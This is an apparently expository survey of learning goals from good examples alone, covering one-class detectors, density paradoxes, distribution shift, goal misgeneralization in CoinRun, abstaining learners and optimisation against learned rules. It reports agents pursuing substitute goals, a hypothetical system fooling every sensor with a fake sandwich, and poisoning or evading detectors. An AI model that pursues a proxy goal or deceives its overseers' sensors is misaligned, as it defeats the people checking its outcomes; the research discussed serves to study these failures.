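(1/N) · Σ ‖G(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

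G(xᵢ; W) is the network's output for example i, the matrices Wˡ are the weights of its layers, and c is now a fixed centre. Training proceeds in three steps:

1. Choose c, usually by averaging the untrained network's outputs on the good examples.
2. Adjust the weights to bring these outputs closer to c, while the second term keeps the weights small.
3. Accept a new case if its output lies within a chosen distance of c.

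The first term, which scores the network's main task, reaches its best value of zero if the network sends every input to c. But such a network can't tell any two inputs apart, a failure known as *hypersphere collapse*.

The original remedy restricts the network's design. If a layer has a bias, a constant added to its output, training can set all the weights to zero and leave the bias to produce c. Designers therefore remove the biases and choose a c that differs from the output of a network with zero weights. They also avoid activation functions with an upper limit, because a unit stuck at its limit outputs a constant, which the next layer can use as a bias. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two alternatives that make the restrictions on biases and activations unnecessary. One injects noise through an additional classification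 loss, and the other penalises the network when its outputs vary too little within a batch of examples. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's main weaknesses, along with the rule of thumb that sets the centre.

A network that avoids collapse can still ignore an important input. Suppose one input is toxin content, which is zero for every good burrito. The weights attached to it are multiplied by zero throughout training, so they have no effect on the first term of the loss, and the second term shrinks them towards zero. The trained network then gives a poisoned burrito nearly the same output as an otherwise identical one without poison. An "and" rule learned from the same examples would have required zero toxin.

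The sphere may also include regions that contain no examples. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a large empty region inside a sphere that Deep SVDD learned. The region is empty because the loss pulls examples towards the centre without making them fill the sphere.

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared 14 detectors on 47 tabular datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random normal case as more normal than a random anomaly, so guessing gives 50%. The one-class support vector machine averaged 66% and Deep SVDD 77%. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, which may have hurt those that depend on a well-chosen width. The researchers also chose those settings by AUROC, which a designer with only good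 examples could not do, because calculating it requires labelled anomalies.

### When strange images look more familiar

The best detector in that comparison averaged 86%. It estimated a probability density, which is high where good cases are concentrated and low elsewhere. To do this it used a *normalizing flow*, a network that converts data into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, so that the density of any case can be calculated exactly. Flagging low-density cases failed badly on images, even though it seems the most natural test for oddity.

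Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then assigned a higher density to pictures of house numbers, from a dataset called SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model also gave the house numbers a higher density. But a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher density.

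Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be far from almost all of its samples. In a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, each measurement varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the density is highest at the centre, where every measurement is 0. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 100, and the distance is close to 10. About 99% of samples lie between 8.2 and 11.8 units from the centre. Fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 5 units, even though the density at the centre is about 5 × 10^21 times the density 10 units away.

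The samples therefore occupy a thin shell, called the *typical set*. Unfamiliar cases with the same centre but half the spread would lie about 5 units from the centre, where the density is roughly 2 × 10^16 times higher than in the shell. A detector that flags low density would rate them as more normal than the good examples. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simpler flow is consistent with this, since the variance of the images helps to explain the gap.

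Recent work has added to this account without settling on one cause. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the problem is worst when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones, and that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. Kim and colleagues found that the problem rarely occurs in tables. They attribute this to tables having few columns, usually fewer than 100, and to those columns being less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restored the expected order by distorting each image more strongly the less it resembled a stored set of good examples. This worked even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, so the useful information must have come from the comparison with the stored examples.

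The density also depends on how someone describes the cases. Suppose burrito diameters are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so every diameter in that range has the same density. If someone records cross-sectional area instead, the narrowest burritos have twice the density of the widest, although the burritos are the same. Schölkopf and colleagues gave this dependence as one reason to estimate a region directly.

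### What current detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that density under the familiar distribution is the wrong quantity for deciding whether a case comes from a different one. A detector has to compare that density with the case's density under the other distribution.

In their example, familiar numbers come from a Gaussian centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Given pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar number, a perfect model of the familiar numbers ranks about 86% correctly. A very bad model, which places the centre far below zero, ranks 92% correctly, because it scores lower numbers as more familiar and the unfamiliar numbers happen to be high. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2, that model would do far worse than chance. The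 best detector therefore depends on what the anomalies are like, which can't be learned from good examples.

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

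Larger models with broader training have better features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested 59 combinations of pretrained models and tasks, fitting detectors only to unlabelled familiar cases. One detector measures a case's *Mahalanobis distance*, its distance from the average representation, scaled by how much the familiar cases vary in each direction. Another uses a small diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, to check whether a case is typical of its surroundings. With older or smaller models, the better detector varied from task to task. With the strongest models, both did well, and almost equally so. The second detector reached an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two similar sets of photographs.

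Density-based methods can also work on such representations. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports results comparable to the best methods, except with convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues' results show that performance depends heavily on the representation. The same seven detectors scored between 84% and 95% on features extracted from CIFAR-10, but between 47% and 54% on features from a set of film reviews.

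These results make Li and colleagues' objection less serious in practice, but part of it remains. They trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much information the features contained. Even with the largest model they tested, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of 100%, and no detector using the same features could close that gap. Detecting unusual cases also differs from recognizing whether a goal has been met, since a new kind of burrito can be unusual and good, and a poisoned one can look ordinary.

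### Searching for a high score

A machine could use a density model as its goal and produce whatever scores highest. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, tried this with image generators. Their method starts generating an image in the usual way, then from a chosen point generates the highest-density image it can reach. On CIFAR-10, every image it produced had a higher density than any of the 512 ordinary samples used for comparison.

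The images were not especially good examples. With larger generators, they were blank, cartoon-like or blurred, depending on when the search for high density began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its density, and more blurring raised it further. Images that contained less information, as measured by the size of their compressed files, tended to have higher density, with a correlation of 97%.

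A score that works well for flagging oddities can therefore be a bad one to maximise. Flagging requires only that good cases rarely score badly, so the highest scores may belong to other cases. In the Gaussian example, the top score belongs to a point that resembles none of the good cases.

One repair is to require a typical score instead of a high one, but a deliberate search can defeat this too. Suppose a detector uses 100 independent measurements, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and accepts burritos whose squared distance from the average is between 78 and 124. It rejects about 10% of good burritos. A burrito with toxin 11 standard deviations above average and ordinary variation elsewhere has a squared distance of about 121 + 99 = 220, so the detector rejects it. But if an attacker makes the other 99 measurements exactly average, the squared distance is 121, and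 the detector accepts it. Li and colleagues add that "typical" has several definitions, which can flag very different cases, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training examples. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that moving an outlier slightly, directly towards or away from the boundary, doesn't move the boundary, so making one bad example slightly more extreme has no effect. Adding many copies of a bad example is more effective. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, at most 50 can lie outside the boundary. If 60 of the examples are identical poisoned burritos, they must all fall on the same side, so the classifier accepts all 60, along with any later copies.

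### Adding a few known anomalies

A designer who has some bad examples can use them to improve the boundary. Tax and Duin used them to tighten the sphere in SVDD, and one version of Deep SVDD also learns from labelled anomalies. In the toxin example, including one burrito with botulinum among the anomalies makes the botulinum input non-zero, so training can give it some weight. If ricin has a separate input, that input is still zero in every example, and the network still learns to ignore it.

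Li and colleagues tested how far this protection extends. They trained a network on two familiar classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes.

They also tested *outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a large set of known outliers. This improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. The equivalent for a goal would be a machine that avoids more bad outcomes but is less reliable when a good one looks slightly different.

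## Distribution shift and the option to abstain

PAC guarantees hold only if new cases come from the distribution that supplied the examples. In practice they often come from a different one, which researchers call a *distribution shift*. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a program trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans, which may miss the signs of COVID-19 because none of its examples showed them.

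This problem affects the closure less, because the proof that it has no false positives holds wherever new cases come from. The proof still depends on the class of rules and on what the learner records.

### Three shifts in one box

Suppose a person accepts any burrito that weighs 200 to 400 grams and is between 50°C and 70°C. The kitchen's burritos weigh 250 to 300 grams and leave at 55°C to 65°C, spread evenly over both ranges. After a few hundred examples, the tightest box covers nearly all of this smaller region, so it accepts nearly everything the kitchen makes.

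The mildest shift changes only the mix of cases. The kitchen buys bigger tortillas, and its burritos now weigh 290 to 390 grams. All of them are good, but the box accepts only those up to 300 grams. There are still no false positives, but the machine rejects about nine out of ten good burritos until someone shows it heavier examples.

Another kind of shift occurs when a feature that never varied in training changes. None of the example burritos contained toxin. If the learner records toxin content, its box has a third dimension that runs from 0 to 0, so it rejects every poisoned burrito. If the learner doesn't record toxin content, it accepts a poisoned burrito that weighs 275 grams and is at 60°C. A rule that uses only weight and temperature can't reject that burrito without also rejecting good ones with the same two measurements.

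Distribution shift does the most harm when the true concept was never in the learner's class. Suppose a person likes burritos of 200 to 250 grams as snacks and of 350 to 400 grams as meals, but nothing in between. No box describes this preference. While the kitchen makes only sizes in those two ranges, the tightest box runs from 200 to 400 grams and makes no mistakes. If the kitchen then adds a 300-gram burrito, the box wrongly accepts it. Nothing in the good examples indicated this error. The guarantee also fails if the person's wishes change after the examples are given, because the learner is then learning the wrong concept.

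### Poison that leaves no trace in the image

Photographs also leave out features, so a good burrito and a poisoned one can produce the same image. A closure over images must then either accept the poisoned burrito or reject the good one, regardless of the hypothesis class or the number of photographs the learner has.

Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem for a system that has to put food in a room. Its training data are camera and scale readings labeled by people, plus signals from a person in the room who presses a button when there is food. A fake sandwich of the right weight would fit all of these data if it looked real to both the camera and the person. They doubt that ever more elaborate sensors would solve the problem for a highly capable system. They want the system to learn a goal about the room itself, so that a plan to fool every sensor at once would get a low rating.

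Drawing the boundary over causes lets a machine use evidence besides the photograph. For example, a machine that cooked the burrito has a record of what went into it, and can use that record to apply a rule about ingredients. But drawing the boundary this way doesn't reveal what the photograph leaves out, so if the photograph is the only evidence, a cautious machine has to decline every burrito that could look the same if it were poisoned.

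### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on goals under distribution shift used a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's behaviour so that it earns more reward. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

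The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it was the same whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

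To find out what the agent had learned instead, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions for positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

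Find-S would have behaved differently. We can describe each outcome by whether the character touched the coin and whether it reached the end. In training, the character did both in successful runs and neither in failed runs, so three conjunctive rules fit: "touched the coin", "reached the end", and "touched the coin and reached the end".

| Rule | Coin touched at the end (training) | Coin touched mid-level | End reached, coin missed |
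|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Coin only | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| End only | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The trained agent behaved roughly as if it had kept only the last rule. Find-S keeps both requirements, and no outcome satisfies both when the coin lies mid-level. It would therefore accept nothing, which would at least be a clear signal to ask someone. The comparison favors Find-S, however, because Find-S was given the two relevant features, while the network had to find its own in the pixels.

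Adding a few training levels that separate the two features can make an agent much more likely to pursue the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalisation without such levels in the rewarded training, though its agent kept learning in the test levels, where it received no reward information.

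### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why an agent may learn a substitute goal even when a small share of training levels separate it from the true one. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score, so training that ends within 0.01 of that score may produce this agent. If most levels in deployment separate the two goals, the agent could fail on most of them.

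They tested this in three maze games, most of which involve a mouse looking for cheese. In two of the games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

Their remedy is a second program that chooses the training levels. It searches for levels where the agent's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best achievable score, is high. If the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and the agent has learned to go there regardless, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program selects more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels.

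The strongest version of the method, which calculated regret exactly, worked even when only one in 100,000 levels in the original training mix separated the goals. But regret is hard to estimate in practice, and in the most complex game, one version that estimated it did worse than standard training.

The method also assumes that designers can generate the separating levels and that the reward is correct in them, but someone who has only good examples has no such reward.

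When no training level separates two features, which one the agent follows depends on the network and its training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents, most of them in two stages with different goals, to pursue coloured shapes, and tested each agent in 276 mazes, one for every pair of 24 objects.

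The agents' choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Agents often kept their first-stage goals through the second stage, even when it no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature less. This suggests that a later round of good examples may fail to correct a goal, because an old goal that still fits the new examples may keep the agent from learning the right one.

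### Answering "I don't know"

The CoinRun agent acted on one of several goals that fitted its training. A learner that keeps all of them can *abstain* when they imply different actions, usually to ask a person.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if the rule it returns labels only positive cases "yes" and only negative cases "no". The rule may also output "I don't know". A rule that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule gives this output on at most a fraction ε of cases. Researchers now use the term *selective classifier* for a rule that can abstain.

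Their learner answers only when every candidate in the version space agrees. For a complicated concept the version space would be too large to list, so a teacher breaks the concept into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax definition of a dependent. The learner first learns "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", then builds the full definition from them. In each lesson it uses only examples on which all the remaining candidates for the earlier parts agree, which keeps errors in one lesson from spreading to the next. A person could teach "not toxic" as an early part of "good burrito", but would need labelled examples of toxic food.

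Learning to give a reliable "no" can take a very large number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that even boxes require exponentially many examples under this definition. Suppose cases are spread evenly and the good ones lie in the middle half of each of 20 measurements. Only about one case in a million is good. Until the learner sees a good case, any new case might lie in a tiny box that contains nothing it has seen, so it has to answer "I don't know" every time. A learner that only has to give reliable "yes" answers can avoid this problem by using the tightest box.

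### A million questions or twenty mistakes

Rivest and Sloan's learner studies random examples before it answers any questions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) removes both the random sampling and the separate study phase. In its framework, called KWIK, an adversary may choose every case. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it abstains. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner may also abstain only a limited number of times.

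If the hypothesis class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep a version space and answer only when all the hypotheses in it agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes the hypotheses that predicted a different one.

Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with hypothesis class H asks at most |H| − 1 questions, or 1,048,575 if H contains 2^20 hypotheses. A learner that instead always answers with the majority of its remaining hypotheses makes at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

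The guest with one forbidden filling shows how much these approaches can differ. Suppose there are 2^20 fillings. The KWIK learner has to ask about each new one. The majority-vote learner accepts every filling, because each one is forbidden under only one hypothesis. It makes one mistake, when it serves the forbidden filling.

If wrongly rejecting a case does little harm, a learner can avoid false positives by guessing "no" whenever it is uncertain, instead of asking questions as a KWIK learner does. For "and" rules with n yes-or-no attributes, Li, Littman and Walsh point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, while a learner that guesses "no" makes only n + 1 mistakes. With 40 attributes, this means 41 mistakes instead of about a million questions. All of the mistakes are good cases that the learner rejected. The most specific rule works this way, but it improves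 only if someone tells the learner about the good cases it rejected.

A learner has to ask more questions when the answers are noisy. Suppose a guest likes the same burrito on some days and not on others, and the learner has to estimate how often the guest likes it. The learner needs 738 answers about that one burrito to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, according to the formula that Li, Littman and Walsh give, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

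Guessing can also leave errors uncorrected when a machine learns only from its own choices. In an example from the same paper, an agent tries one of three routes and fits a plausible set of costs to what it observes. By this estimate, the route it took has the lowest cost, 13, and a second route has a cost of 14. The second route's true cost is 12, but the agent never tries it and so never corrects its estimate. A KWIK learner identifies which costs its observations determine, finds that part of the second route is not among them, and tries that route. This is sensible when the worst result is a longer walk, but a machine should ask before trying an untested ingredient.

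KWIK learning still needs the hypothesis class to contain the true concept. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about the type of tank and another about brightness would ask about a bright photograph of an American tank. If it had only the hypothesis about brightness, it would label the tank Soviet without asking.

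*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extended the framework to targets outside the class. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must provide can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if all the hypotheses are linear.

### An agent that asked too late

A neural network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses, so its uncertainty has to be measured some other way. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several measures in CoinRun. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then played 1,000 test levels with the coin in random places. When the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next move.

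Five of the methods measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move. All five did better than never asking for help, but the agent asked mostly when it reached the wall on the right, long after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, the one-class network, to flag unusual scenes. This worked better, especially when applied to the agent's internal features instead of the raw image, but it still did only about as well as asking at random moments. The first five methods did worse than asking at random.

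To see how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges, where a wrong jump could miss a coin. They suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

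If so, better thresholds would not have helped. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching a place it could find without looking for the coin, so it had no need to represent the coin. A measure of doubt based on those features can't detect a misplaced coin, just as a rule about weight and temperature can't detect a toxin.

### Learning from unlabelled new cases

A learner can also look for signs of a shift in unlabelled new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues call their version *PQ learning*, where P is the training distribution and Q, which may be completely different, is the distribution in use. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a rule and a set of cases on which it will abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of Q that it misclassifies plus the share of P on which it abstains must be at most ε.

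The definition limits abstention on P because no fixed limit on Q is possible. If Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on everything may be the right response. But the abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the fraction of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the kitchen with bigger tortillas, this distance is 0.9. The learner may therefore abstain on slightly more than 90% of the new burritos, about the same share the tightest box rejected.

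Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary rule h on the labelled cases.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new cases.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, then repeat with the remaining cases until no such rule exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true concept agrees with h on every training case. When the algorithm stops, the true concept therefore disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the new cases, because otherwise step 2 would have found it. The algorithm also never abstains on a training case, so it rarely abstains on similar new cases.

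Suppose the forbidden filling never appeared in training, and h accepts everything. If that filling makes up 30% of new orders, the rule "everything except this filling" fits the training data and disagrees with h on those orders, so the learner abstains on them. If the filling makes up less than a fraction ε of new orders, the learner keeps accepting it. As in ordinary PAC learning, the guarantee limits how often errors happen but not how serious they are.

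For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner misclassifies at most 2ε\* of Q and abstains on at most ε\* of P, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For boxes with two measurements, d is 4, and reaching ε\* = δ = 0.05 takes about 164,000 labelled cases and as many unlabelled ones. The number of cases grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of the usual 1/ε, and for some classes this is provably unavoidable. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of cases, the combined rate of errors and abstentions can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η. Even if the best rule is 99% correct, errors and abstentions may therefore total about 10% of cases, up to a constant factor.

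In an experiment with handwritten letters, a classifier was trained on lower-case letters and then given a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A label-free variant of the algorithm abstained mostly on the capitals.

Computing time is a further obstacle. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a 2021 result by Kalai and Kanade that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to a different model for one-sided noise, which they also call reliable learning. Fast PQ learning seems unlikely even for "and" rules, because it would provide a fast way to learn rules that join many "and" rules with "or", which had long been an open problem.

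### When no detector can work

PQ learning requires a batch of new cases. Without one, detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible for any algorithm. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers a learner that is trained on cases from one distribution and must later detect cases from another that it has never seen. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect in general, because the same case can come from either. The paper shows that the task can be unlearnable even when the distributions don't overlap.

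Suppose there are a million possible fillings, and a kitchen uses an arbitrary half of them. After 1,000 orders, nearly half a million of the kitchen's own fillings have not appeared, and nothing distinguishes them from the half million it never uses. Ben-David and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar cases can be viewed as learning from positive examples alone, so a detector has the same difficulty as a learner that has to guess a forbidden filling.

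Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out exact conditions for learnability in several settings. If familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap and the detector is a fully connected neural network, the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little help in practice because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 different values, far too many for a sample to cover. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is possible in more restricted settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar images clearly differ in meaning.

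*A Closer Look* adds that some otherwise impossible cases become possible if the number of examples may depend on the distributions. But the designer doesn't know the unfamiliar distribution, so they may be unable to tell in advance how many examples are enough.

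## What happens when a system optimises for the learned concept

A machine with a learned goal searches the outcomes it could produce and picks the one that its rule scores highest, or the one that is easiest to produce among those its rule accepts. The rule's accuracy on outcomes drawn at random is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the outcomes the machine picks.

### One error in 10,000

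Suppose a classifier scores possible burritos, and its only errors are bad burritos that it scores above every good one. These make up one in 10,000 candidates, so its accuracy on random candidates is 99.99%. The machine draws n candidates at random and makes the one with the highest score. It makes a bad burrito whenever the draw contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.9999^n.

| Candidates searched | Chance of making a bad burrito |
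|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because someone who checks 1,000 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding no errors.

If the errors were ten times rarer, the machine could search only ten times as many candidates at the same risk. For the risk to stay at 1% with 100,000 candidates, no more than about one candidate in ten million could be a false positive. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, the PAC formula requires 231 labelled examples at an error rate of 5%, but about 115 million at this lower rate.

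The result depends on the bad burrito having the top score. If half of all candidates were good and the machine picked at random among those the classifier accepts, it would make a bad burrito about once in 5,000 attempts, however many candidates it looked at. The closure is safe under any amount of search, as long as its guarantee holds.

### When cases move to meet the rule

Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, with people in place of a machine. A lender publishes the credit score it requires for a loan, and applicants just below the cut-off pay off debts to reach it. The improvement is real, so an applicant who reaches a score this way is as reliable as anyone else who has it.

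Let f\* be the true concept, h the published rule and Δ(x) the set of cases that x can turn into. A case that h accepts stays as it is. A case that h rejects moves to some case in Δ(x) that h accepts, or stays put if there is none. If Δₕ(x) is the set of places where x may end up, the loss is

Loss(x) = max over x′ in Δₕ(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ f\*(x′)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the rule is wrong about x′ and 0 if it is right. Taking the maximum means x counts as an error if it could move to any case the rule gets wrong. A good case that the rule rejects is not an error if it can only move to accepted cases that are also good.

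Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, applicants who score at least 0.60 will repay, and anyone can raise their score by up to 0.05.

| Published cut-off | Errors if nobody moves | Errors after people move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.57 | 3% | 8% |

Cut-offs of 0.63 and 0.57 are equally far from the correct cut-off of 0.60, but only the lower one causes errors. With a cut-off of 0.63, everyone between 0.58 and 0.63 improves enough to qualify, and all of them will repay. With a cut-off of 0.57, applicants between 0.52 and 0.57 can qualify while still below 0.60, and those between 0.57 and 0.60 have no reason to improve because they already qualify.

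The lender can be cautious and set its cutoff at the lowest score among past customers who repaid. If this cutoff is within 0.05 of the true threshold, the error is exactly zero, and 59 random examples are enough to achieve that with 95% probability. If applicants couldn't raise their scores, a finite sample would almost always leave some error.

A false positive can cause a high error rate even if random sampling would practically never find it. In another of Attias and colleagues' examples, cases are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those between ¼ and ¾ are good, except for a single number b. Random examples practically never include b, so an ordinary learner can ignore it. Suppose, though, that cases outside the middle range can move anywhere, while those inside it can't move. If the rule accepts b, all the outer cases, which make up half the total, can move there and be wrongly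 accepted, so the error is at least 50%. The learner can lower this risk by accepting only part of the middle range, but then it wrongly rejects good cases that can't move. Attias and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below 25%, although the class has a finite VC dimension.

### Why the narrowest rule wins

Attias and colleagues prove that the closure works for every intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension, whatever moves are possible. The number of examples is the same as without movement. The proof considers three kinds of case:

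- If the closure accepts a case, the case is good and stays where it is.
- If the closure rejects a case that can move into it, the case ends up inside the closure, where everything is good.
- If the closure rejects a case that can't move into it, this is an error only if the case is good. Such errors are ordinary false negatives, which a large enough sample limits to a fraction ε.

Movement can therefore only reduce the closure's error.

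Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, worked out which classes a proper learner can handle for every distribution and every set of possible moves. The class must have finite VC dimension. It must also contain the closure of the examples whenever they include at least one bad case. The closure is the *least consistent* rule, which fits the examples and accepts only cases that every other fitting rule accepts.

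To see why this is necessary, suppose that some set of examples includes a bad case but has no least consistent rule. Suppose also that new cases come only from these examples, and that the bad case can move anywhere while the others stay fixed. If the learner's rule doesn't fit the examples, it makes an error on one of them. If it does fit, some other fitting rule rejects a case that the learner's rule accepts. That other rule may be the true concept, and then the bad case can move to the case that the learner's rule wrongly accepts.

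The condition is also sufficient. If the examples include a bad case, the learner returns the smallest rule that fits them, and every case that moves becomes good. If all the examples are good, the learner can return any rule that fits them. Bad cases are then probably rare, and the rule probably accepts nearly everything, so hardly any cases move.

Attias and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks on three real datasets and an artificial one. For each test case that a network rejected, they searched for changes within a fixed budget that would make the network accept it. With ordinary training, the benefits of these changes mostly cancelled out. Networks with a heavier penalty for false positives started with more errors, but these fell quickly as the budget grew, sometimes to zero. The penalty worked better than raising the acceptance threshold to 90%, though both methods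 used negative examples in training.

### How a machine differs from a loan applicant

Like the applicants, a goal-seeking machine goes wherever its rule accepts. False positives are therefore harmful, but many false negatives are not, because the machine needs only one good outcome that it can reach. Attias and colleagues show that in the extreme case where everyone can move anywhere, a rule that accepts only one known good case has zero error, however complicated the concept is.

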